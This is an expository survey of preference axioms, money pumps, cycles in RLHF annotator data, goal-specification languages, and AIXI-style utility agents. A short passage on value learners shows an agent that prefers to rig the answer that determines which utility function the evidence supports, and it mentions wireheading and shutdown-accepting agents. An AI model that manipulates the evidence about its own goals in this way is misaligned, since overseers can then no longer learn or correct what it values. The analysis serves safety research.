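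The agent can easily avoid this by refusing either offer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that it should refuse the first, since accepting might leave it with A− and can't leave it with anything it prefers to A. He then constructs a longer sequence in which this same caution causes the loss. A−− is the egg minus two dollars, B− is the album minus one, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

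| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | Keep A |

A cautious agent reasons backwards from the end:

- At offer 4 it might do either, because it has a gap between A and B−.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. So it would accept B.
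- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between A−− and B, and it might do either.
- At offer 1, refusing might therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A−.

The agent loses a dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer. Unlike the two-offer version, this pump doesn't rely on an unlucky choice between options the agent can't compare.

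The argument assumes that what an agent may choose now depends only on the options still open, not on those it has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability. Thornley rejects it and proposes a rule that the agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier.

Under this rule, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album refuses A− and keeps the album. In the longer sequence, an agent that refuses A− at offer 1 won't take A−− at offer 2. If it then refuses B at offer 3, it won't take B− at offer 4, so it keeps the egg. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the egg or the album. The egg is better than A−, and the album is not worse than A−, so the cautious agent refuses offer 1 and loses nothing.

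Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the rule forbids B because the agent turned down A, and the only other option, C, is worse than B. Then B and C are both worse than A, so an agent that saw this choice coming would not have turned down A.

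*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea into a general rule for choosing between plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable under its current preferences, then picks one that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

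Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on the grounds that the option turned down is a sunk cost. The egg is no longer available when the second offer arrives, so it should not matter then. But people usually object to sunk-cost reasoning because it leads someone to take the worse of the options still open, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's rule only decides between options when the agent prefers neither, so following it never makes the agent take an option it considers worse. The agent does need to remember what it has refused, so its policy depends on history.

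The money pump therefore shows that an agent with incomplete preferences that satisfies separability can be exploited, but not which of the two it should give up. The choice also affects the arguments for other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

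### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

Another argument is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would have a reason to close them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

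Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract. With some probability, John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his veto on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, after which a utility function describes it.

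*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges several weak points in its argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely. Thornley adds in a comment that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. An agent that plans ahead can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without changing its preferences.

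A related worry is that an agent following Petersen's rule would gradually come to behave as if its preferences had no gaps, because each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. Petersen calls this "trammelling". He proves that it can't happen if no unforeseen options appear, and that otherwise the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it can go. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule then completes the agent's preferences all at once, at the first step.

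A single run may not show whether an agent has a gap in its preferences, since an observer can always find a utility function that fits what the agent did. Separate runs can show it. Suppose the agent takes the album over the egg plus a dollar, and on another occasion takes the egg over the album plus a dollar. No utility function that values the dollar allows both choices, because the album would have to be worth more than the egg and the egg more than the album. An agent with a gap between the two can make both choices without ever acting against a preference. The dispute matters in AI safety because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build agents that accept being shut down.

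### How pooled judgements go in circles

Cyclic preferences are harder to defend than incomplete ones. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, ending up with A again and three dollars less. But a group's preferences can be cyclic even if each member ranks the options consistently.

This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give each response a score that fits their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

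| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | C |
| Eli | B | C | A |
| Fay | C | A | B |

Dana and Fay prefer A to B, Dana and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the group's preferences form a circle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in elections.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who proposed it in 1952. It gives each response x a score r(x) and sets the probability that x beats y to

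P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and the difference r(x) − r(y) is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses x over y. Training sets the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

To match odds of two to one in all three comparisons, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to be ln 2, or about 0.69. But they always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. By symmetry, the model fits best when it gives all three responses the same score, which predicts even odds in every comparison. Three annotators choosing at random would, on average, lead to the same scores.

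A tie is reasonable here, since each response is one person's first choice, another's second and another's last. The outcome is worse when some comparisons are missing. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other two majorities perfectly, with a difference of ln 2 for each. It then predicts that A beats C with odds of four to one, or 80% of the time, although only Dana prefers A to C.

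Bradley–Terry scores can also differ from majority preferences when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C. But all five annotators prefer B to C, so if everyone compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons and A wins six. When each pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their number of wins, so B gets the highest score. B may even be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank A last.

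The same rankings can therefore yield different group preferences, depending on how they are combined. If a response counts as better only when every annotator agrees, as with the set U, then Dana, Eli and Fay's group has no preference between any two responses. Majority voting gives a cycle, and Bradley–Terry gives a tie. Adding up the annotators' utilities could also provide a scalar reward for the group, and would always produce a complete and transitive ranking. But pairwise votes don't measure how strongly each annotator feels, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each annotator. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward modelling as, at best, compressing many dimensions of preference into a single scalar function.

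### How often do cycles occur?

If three annotators ranked three responses at random, their rankings would produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time (12 of the 6³ = 216 possible combinations). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that for random rankings by five or more annotators, the probability stays above a fixed positive number, so recruiting more people doesn't make cycles disappear. Real annotators agree much more than random ones do, so this result does not estimate how often cycles occur in real feedback.

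Other recent work looks for cycles in the judgements of language models, which developers often use in place of human annotators. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests LLaMA 3 models on responses from two public datasets, and varies the order of the options so that position bias isn't mistaken for a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose repeatedly between items from a fixed list. It explains the resulting cycles in the same way as those of Dana, Eli and Fay: the model's choices come from several coherent rankings and look incoherent only when pooled.

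One person's judgements could form a cycle for the same reason. Lambert notes that annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples, while the reward model treats the labels as independent. Someone who values brevity in the morning and detail in the afternoon could produce a cycle without having circular preferences at any one time. If the data recorded the annotator and the time, separate scalar rewards might fit easily. This is similar to state augmentation, where extra information also removes an apparent limit of scalar reward.

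None of this work measures how often human annotators' majorities form cycles, so it doesn't establish how much a Bradley–Terry model loses in practice.

### Learning from comparisons without a score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the built-in assumption of transitivity a decisive disadvantage of models like Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this assumption by training a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't derive this probability from a separate score for each response, it can represent a cycle.

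With no score to maximise, the method needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which two policies each produce a response and the preferred response wins. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. For Dana, Eli and Fay's responses, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

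The difference from a scalar reward is clearer when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Always C | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Equilibrium: A ⅙, B ⅙, C ⅔ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A has the most wins, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it the highest score, and a policy that only maximises the score always produces A. That policy loses to C 60% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. But against an opponent that picks its response at random, always producing A wins 60% of the time and the equilibrium policy wins only 50%. The equilibrium policy is useful only if the designer wants protection against the strongest opponent.

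As with limits on an average cost, the best policy here has to randomise, and no fixed scalar reward on the responses can require that. But training can still use scalar rewards. Against a fixed opponent, a response's chance of winning is a number that the policy can maximise, and it changes only when the opponent does. According to the survey, earlier work by Wang and others reduced the problem to a game with numerical rewards. Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Self-play preference optimisation methods, which followed in 2024, use the policy as its own opponent. One version samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how many of the others it beats.

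Comparing responses two at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. General preference models reduce the computation by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, a response with the numbers (x₁, x₂) beats one with the numbers (y₁, y₂) if x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is positive. If three responses are spaced evenly around a circle centered at (0, 0), each beats the next one counterclockwise, so the preferences form a cycle.

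*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) introduces HRC, a model that separates the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part, and compares it with a general preference model. The test uses responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which are rated on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. Three of the responses form a cycle because each wins on a different quality, and in some tests a fourth beats all of them. Both kinds of model first learn that the fourth response beats the other three, which raises their accuracy from 50% to 75%, as expected from getting half of the six pairs right and guessing the rest. HRC gets through this stage faster and ends with higher accuracy, while a general preference model with only two numbers per response never learns the cycle.

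The failure occurs because the other three responses can all lose to the fourth only if they lie within the same half of the circle, and three responses within half a circle can't form a cycle. Representing each response with more numbers removes this obstacle. The experiment uses deliberately constructed cycles and measures how well the models predict comparisons, so HRC's advantage does not show that a language model trained on it would give better answers than one trained on a scalar reward.

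## What do richer goal languages add, and what do they cost?

When no Markov reward captures a goal, a designer can instead state it as a logical formula, a diagram of the task's stages, or a condition on averages. These are all languages for goals, as is Markov reward. Some that look richer than Markov reward can't express every goal it can, and the most general ones give a learning algorithm little guidance.

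### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 goal languages in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a goal as a complete, transitive ranking of policies, so any two policies can be compared and preferences can't be cyclic. The policies may randomise, but they depend only on the current state. Language X is at least as expressive as language Y if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. One ranking that Y can produce and X can't, in a single environment, is enough to disprove this.

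These are some of the languages:

| Language | Score of a policy |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards |
| Average reward | Long-run average reward per step |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards that depend on a finite memory |
| Temporal logic | Probability that a formula comes true |
| Regularised reward | Markov reward minus a term that depends on the action probabilities |
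| Outer function | f(expected return), for any function f |
| Function of the history | Expected value of f(history), for any function f |

Subramani and colleagues determined, for all 289 ordered pairs of goal languages, whether one can express every policy ranking that the other can. The languages form a partial order, with Markov reward near the bottom and direct rankings of policies at the top. Average reward, reward machines, temporal logic, regularised reward and outer functions are all incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can express a ranking that the other can't.

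One of the separating tasks is to never do a particular thing. For example, suppose a robot's owner wants it never to leave its desk. At each step, the robot either stays or, with probability α, walks out through a door that locks behind it. If α is above 0, the probability that the robot is still there after n steps is (1 − α)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0, so it is certain to leave eventually. The probability of "never leaves" is therefore 1 when α = 0 and 0 for every other α. Temporal logic ranks the policies by this probability, with "always stay" on top and all the others tied. Average reward gives the same ranking if each step at the desk earns 1, because a robot that leaves earns nothing for the rest of an infinite run.

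Discounted rewards can't produce this ranking. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 for each step that starts at the desk, always staying is worth 100, leaving with a one-in-a-million chance per step is worth 99.99, and leaving at once is worth 1. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because the distant future hardly affects a discounted return, so a tiny change in α makes only a tiny change in value. If every α above 0 had the same value, α = 0 would have that value too. Reward machines fail for the same reason. The simple reward does make "always stay" optimal, though, so a designer who only cares about the best policy loses nothing here.

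A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a history, so when outcomes are deterministic it can only sort patrols into two groups. The jeweller needs three, because NS and SN are better than SS, and SS is better than NN. In a simpler example from Subramani and colleagues, an agent in a single state has three actions, which a Markov reward can rank with values of 1, 0 and −1, but no formula can rank all three. Average reward can't distinguish two routes that lead to the same endless corridor, because the few steps in which they differ don't affect an average over infinitely many steps.

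An outer function can express the guard robot's original task without any memory. The reward is 1 for N and −1 for S on the first check, and −1 for N and 1 for S on the second. Without discounting, NS returns 2, SN returns −2, and NN and SS return 0. Taking absolute values gives the owner's ranking of the four patrols. But if the robot tosses a coin before each check, half of its patrols are good, yet its expected return is 0, so it scores no higher than a robot that always does NN. Only the version that applies the absolute value to each patrol's return before averaging is an expected utility, and it gives the coin-tossing robot a score of 1, halfway between a bad patrol and a good one.

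Outer functions can also express goals that no function of the history can. Suppose an owner wants the robot to go north with probability at least ½ and cares about nothing else. Always going north must beat always going south, so the northern history needs the higher utility. A coin toss then has an expected utility halfway between the two, so it ranks below always going north, even though the owner considers it just as good. This is another violation of independence. Given the vNM theorem, Subramani and colleagues wonder whether going beyond functions of the history gains much.

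Some of the proven equivalences have little practical use. For example, a Markov return can express any function of the history if an arbitrary function f is applied to it before averaging. If N earns a reward of 1 and S a reward of 2, with γ = 0.1, the patrol NSSN has a return of 1.221. The digits record the whole patrol in order, and f can give each such return any score. But a computer that keeps 16 digits loses every check after the sixteenth. Similarly, matching every function of the visit counts can require a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, or 48 rewards for an environment with four states and three actions.

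Subramani and colleagues argue that no language is both among the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness, but they only suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable, and they list not having assessed this as a limitation. How the languages compare in expressiveness also depends on whether policies can have memory. Rankings based on visit counts are near the top for memoryless policies, but they can't express everything that reward machines can when policies have memory.

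### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which means a fixed set of internal states with rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one by its states, a starting state u₀, any terminal states, a rule that gives the next state after each event, and a rule that gives the reward. A labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events, such as "the robot checked the north door". The guard robot's task needs three states and an end:

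| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no checks yet) | N | u_N | 0 |
| u₀ | S | u_S | 0 |
| u_N (north checked) | N | end | 0 |
| u_N | S | end | 1 |
| u_S (south checked) | N | end | 1 |
| u_S | S | end | 0 |

The last reward becomes 0.3 for the jeweller. In an endless patrol that should alternate between the doors, each check leads to u_N or u_S instead of to the end.

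The reward is Markov if the state includes both the robot's surroundings and the machine's state, so a reward machine is a systematic way to augment the state. Ordinary algorithms still work on the combined state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that one of them converges to an optimal policy in the limit if it stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

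Toro Icarte and colleagues see a further advantage in letting the agent inspect the machine. Someone has to program the reward function anyway, so they see little reason to hide it from the agent. Suppose the robot checks N twice and earns 0. Using the machine, it can work out that the same second check would have earned 1 if it had checked S first, and learn from both cases. They call such hypothetical cases counterfactual experiences. In their experiments, methods that exploit the machine's structure needed less experience and reached better policies.

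A finite machine can't count without limit. If the owner wants the robot to have checked both doors equally often, the machine has to track the difference between the two counts. For a patrol of at most 40 checks, it can use one state for each possible difference, but a patrol of unlimited length would need infinitely many states. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes automata that can count. The labelling function is another practical difficulty, because the designer needs a reliable way to detect each event. If a sensor mistakes one door for the other, the machine moves to the wrong state and may evaluate everything that follows incorrectly.

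### "Always" and "eventually"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for verifying that computer systems behave correctly. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). The guard robot's task is

(N ∧ X S) ∨ (S ∧ X N),

or "north and then south, or south and then north". Operators can be nested. F G up means that a pendulum eventually swings up and stays up for ever, and G F N means that the robot checks the north door infinitely often. No reward has returns that match this last goal, even if it depends on the entire history, but in LTL it takes three letters.

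The agent aims to maximise the probability that the formula is true. This probability is an expected utility, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so using LTL doesn't mean giving up the vNM axioms. The difficulty is in learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which formulas allow a standard guarantee that the algorithm will very likely find a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of practice, where that amount is fixed without knowing the environment's probabilities.

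Suppose an agent is in a room with two levers, and its goal is F exit. One lever opens the exit with probability p each time the agent pulls it. The other opens a trapdoor to a pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent doesn't know which lever is which. If it always pulls the exit lever, it will eventually reach the exit with probability 1, but if it always pulls the trapdoor lever, it never will.

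After n practice pulls, the chance that anything has happened is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million pulls and p = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 0.1%. If nothing has happened, the agent can only guess, and will choose the lever that dooms it half the time. However many practice pulls the designer allows, p might be small enough to make them useless.

The same ignorance does almost no harm under a discounted reward. If reaching the exit earns 1 and γ = 0.99, always pulling the right lever is worth only about 10⁻⁷ because success will probably take so long, so choosing the wrong lever loses the agent almost no reward. Discounting makes the problem learnable by making distant success nearly worthless, which an owner who wrote "eventually" did not want.

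Yang and colleagues prove that a formula allows the guarantee if and only if we can always tell whether it is true after some fixed number of steps. The guard robot's formula qualifies because two checks settle it. "Eventually" and "always" formulas generally don't, and average reward has a similar problem without assumptions about the environment. Such assumptions are one remedy. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, for example, the chance of seeing nothing in 1,000 pulls is below one in 20,000. Other remedies are to restrict the formulas to a finite horizon, accept confidence intervals that may be uninformative, or replace the goal with a discounted or otherwise altered version.

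The theorem concerns the worst case, so agents may still learn LTL goals in ordinary buildings. The same problem affects any language that can express "eventually" with no deadline and no discount, whether or not it uses logical notation.

### Goals about totals and frequencies

Some goals concern the distribution of returns. Suppose a delivery robot should bring between 8 and 10 parcels to a small storeroom in one shift, and before each trip it chooses either a short route that yields 1 parcel or a long one that yields 3. On its last trip, it should take the long route if it has brought 6 parcels and the short route if it has brought 9. If the state includes a running total, a reward of 1 at the end for a total within the range expresses this goal. Abel and Ho cite work by Ávila Pires and others (2025) that treats such goals in general by adding a "stock" to the state that tracks the accumulated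 reward.

With one more step, a running total also helps with goals that violate independence. The average of the worst 10% of returns equals the highest value, over all numbers b, of

b − 10 × E[max(b − G, 0)].

For a fixed b, this is an expected utility that an agent with a running total can maximise. No single reward expresses the goal, but the designer can find the best policy for it by solving this scalar problem for many values of b and keeping the policy with the highest score.

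Convex goals, which concern how often the agent visits each state, need a different technique. Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. Suppose a robot should divide its time evenly between two posts. If x is the fraction of time it spends at the north post, the aim is to minimise x² + (1 − x)². A fixed reward favours one post or leaves the robot indifferent. But the designer can change the reward during training, setting it at each post to −2 times the fraction of time spent there so far. If the split is 70 to 30, the reward is −1.4 at the north post and −0.6 at the south post, so training shifts the robot south. The average over many rounds approaches an even split.

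The training algorithm receives only a scalar reward, as it does when an adjustable weight enforces a limit on an average. However, the designer has to remember that the goal is about expected frequencies. If the goal is to split time equally between two posts, a robot can satisfy it perfectly by tossing a coin once and staying at the chosen post forever.

### Two ways to state the same goal

Comparisons of expressiveness only concern which preferences a language can state, or what Abel and Ho call a goal's meaning. The form of a goal also matters. They suggest that eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but that the second is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

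Two ways of writing the same preferences can differ greatly in how much computation they require. An owner who wants the guard robot to alternate doors for 40 checks could list the utilities of all 1.1 trillion patrols or write a reward machine with three states. The reward machine allows dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robot then needs only a few values for each remaining check and doesn't have to compare whole patrols.

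The form of goals also affects how they combine. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another route to the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan. The method of combining goals matters too. Suppose a robot should water the plants and feed the cat. One plan certainly waters the plants but never feeds the cat, and another does both with a probability of 40% and otherwise does neither. If each task earns a reward of 1 and the rewards are added, the first plan scores 1 and the second 0.8, because success at one task can make up for failure at the other. Under the formula "F watered ∧ F fed", which requires both tasks, the first plan scores 0 and the second 0.4. Abel and Ho point to work by Tasse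 and others that defines "and", "or" and "not" for rewards under a few assumptions, so a designer can sometimes combine goals this way while still using rewards.

A goal language can also make goals easier to reuse. The guard robot's formula refers to doors rather than map coordinates, so in a new building the designer only has to update the labelling function. A reward that lists a number for each location has to be rewritten.

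Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists these practical advantages next to expressiveness. Its main contrasts include:

| Language | Expressiveness relative to Markov reward | Advantage of its form |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The baseline | Dynamic programming |
| Distribution of returns, ranked by its mean | The same | Helps generalisation |
| First-order logic | The same | Builds goals out of propositions |
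| Temporal logic | Greater, including goals about time | Builds goals out of propositions |
| Reward programs | Greater, including goals about time | Varies |

The table also lists average, constrained and lexicographic rewards as more expressive. For average reward, this can only mean that it expresses some goals that Markov reward can't, because Subramani and colleagues prove that it can't express others that Markov reward can. The same is true of LTL formulas. However, the temporal logic row cites work on reward machines, which can express everything that a Markov reward can.

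Davidson and others (2025) represent a goal as a reward program, which is a program that produces rewards. Abel and Ho remark that this fits Sutton's hypothesis while giving the goal more structure. A program can count, so a few lines can reward the guard robot whenever it has checked both doors equally often, however long the patrol. However, no algorithm can always determine whether two arbitrary programs give the same rewards for every sequence of events, though one can for reward machines. A designer who rewrites a goal as a shorter program may therefore have no general way to check that it is still the same goal.

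## Is a separate reward channel redundant?

If a designer writes a goal as a reward machine or a program, the agent can run it and calculate its own rewards, so there seems to be no need to send it any. The redundancy argument extends this to every goal:

1. The return assigns one number to each complete history, so it is a utility function over histories.
2. An agent can hold any utility function over histories directly and use it to score the futures it is considering.
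3. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same utility function rank all policies in the same order, wherever the function came from.
4. Therefore, a reward channel doesn't let an agent have any goal that it couldn't have without one.

The first premise is ambiguous. If rewards arrive as input, they are part of the history, and the return is a function of those entries. If the guard robot's owner scores each check on a keypad, the robot's utility function could be "the total of the numbers from the keypad". This is always possible, but it only turns the keypad into one more sensor, which the robot still needs. Alternatively, the robot could apply the owner's scoring rule to its own record of the doors, and the owner could take the keypad away. This works only if the robot's remaining observations are enough to determine how good the patrol was.

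### AIXI with and without rewards

AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, makes the argument precise. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It considers every program that could be producing its percepts, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Take all the programs that fit the history h so far. The share of their weight that belongs to programs that would output e after action a is ξ(e | h, a), AIXI's probability for e. If the agent acts for m steps, the rule is

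Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h·ae)], with V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a),

where V is 0 after step m. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. The calculation works backwards from the last step, averaging over percepts and assuming that the agent will choose the best action each time.

To give AIXI a utility function U over complete histories instead, we delete r and start the calculation from U:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · V(h·ae), with V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a),

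where V(h) is U(h) after step m. If U adds up the rewards in the history, both rules choose the same actions, because the rewards already received add the same amount to every option. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes the same relationship for utilities assigned at each step: reinforcement learning is the special case in which the utility equals the last reward received.

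Other utility functions ignore rewards. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, for instance, can use the utility 1 − ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it assigned in advance to the history h. A history with a probability of ⅛ has a utility of ⅞, and less likely histories have higher utilities, so the agent looks for surprises. Nobody could send it this utility as a reward without knowing its beliefs.

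An agent with a built-in utility function can also know more at the start. Suppose the guard robot has just checked the north door and only two programs fit its history so far. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for switching doors. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for any check at the north door. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 for S and 0.2 for N. It checks S without being certain that the owner will reward it. With the owner's utility function built in, the robot scores S at 1 and N at 0 under either program.

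A utility function over histories still covers only what the agent can observe. Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), proposes a utility U(q, a₁…aₘ) that depends on the program q that the world runs on and on the agent's actions. Two programs can then have different utilities even if they produce the same percepts, for example because a door that the robot can't see is locked in one and open in the other. But U is much harder to design, because it has to determine everything that happens in any possible program. For example, it has to identify the door however the program represents doors.

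Even this utility has an equivalent over histories. It gives each complete history the average of U over the programs that fit it, in proportion to their weights. If a locked door is worth 1 and an open one 0, and the door is locked in programs with three quarters of the weight, the history scores 0.75. Each policy's expected utility stays the same. However, the averaged function mixes what the owner wants with what the robot believes, so a robot with different beliefs would need a different function for the same goal.

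### Dewey's value learners

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposes replacing reward as the basis for very capable agents. He argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. He also objects that such agents discard all non-reward information. AIXI uses its observations to predict rewards, but when it scores a possible future, a camera image of a burgled building lowers the score only if a low reward comes with it. Dewey's first alternative is an observation-utility maximiser, which scores the whole history of observations and actions with a fixed utility function, as in the second version of AIXI's rule.

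When an early draft circulated in 2011, critics replied that the proposed agent was still a reward maximiser, because it behaves identically to one whose reward is 0 until the last step and U(h) on that step. Dewey answered that rewards come from the environment, so an agent whose rewards are set by definition isn't a reward maximiser.

The critics are right that the same numbers lead to the same choices. But an agent that receives those numbers has to predict what their sender will do. Suppose the owner is sleepy on Fridays and presses 1 after every patrol. A robot that maximises key presses then rates NN as highly as NS on Fridays, while a robot with the owner's utility function still rates NN as bad. This difference also matters when an agent can influence the person at the keypad.

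A fixed utility function has to be written by someone, and Dewey's second alternative, the value learner, relaxes this requirement. The designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for how strongly each history supports each candidate. The agent scores a history as

Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h),

which is its average utility over the candidates, weighted by the evidence in that same history. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a drone that brings you a sandwich either at home or at work. If its observations make it 90% likely that you are at home, and a sandwich in the right place is worth 1, then delivering it to your home scores 0.9 and delivering it to your workplace scores 0.1.

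Dewey claims that a value learner can learn any initially unknown utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Rewards entered on a keypad could be part of that evidence, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses observed rewards this way. So a value learner may well have a keypad, but it doesn't try to maximise those rewards.

The redundancy argument also applies to agents that learn their reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that when an agent learns a reward function over histories, the weighted sum of the candidate reward functions is itself a single fixed function of the history. A value learner therefore also has one utility function, expressed indirectly.

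That function may not serve anybody's goals. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows that if the agent can influence which candidate the evidence supports, it may sacrifice reward with certainty under every candidate. Here is a simple case:

| What the agent does | Score under u₁ | Score under u₂ | Candidate the evidence then supports | Agent's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 10 | 1 | u₂ | 1 |
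| Rigs the answer | 9 | 0 | u₁ | 9 |

The agent prefers to rig the answer, even though doing so loses a point whichever candidate is right. Its preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms, so the only fault is in what the designer chose to count as evidence.

### Do general utility functions lose anything?

A discounted sum of bounded rewards has convenient mathematical properties that an arbitrary utility function may lack. Wyeth and Hutter investigate which of AIXI's properties still hold when a utility function replaces the rewards. They want a wider class of agents partly because a modular utility function that users can specify might help with AI alignment.

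Like Wyeth and Hutter, Mennen relies on a continuity condition to guarantee an optimal policy, but he also suggests that an agent without this guarantee could commit at the start to a policy within some small ε of the best achievable utility. In the case of the worn lock, replacing it at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, so with ε = 0.01, any plan to replace it after step 100 is good enough, as long as the agent sticks to the plan.

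A less obvious difficulty is that some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations. Stopping could mean that the agent dies, in which case the designer has to assign utilities to unfinished histories. It could also mean only that the program makes no further prediction, and they handle this ignorance with the Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst possible continuation.

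The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. Recall their choice between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with a 50% risk of stopping first. If stopping is death, always choosing 2 is worth ⅔, against 1 for always choosing 1. If stopping means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step. The value W of always choosing 2 then satisfies

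W = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + ½W),

which gives W = 4/3, so choosing 2 is now better. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation pays nothing and the value returns to ⅔. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual value always equals the pessimistic one when there are finitely many possible rewards, including 0, and none is negative. A designer who works only with rewards of this kind never has to notice the choice, whereas a general utility function forces it into the open.

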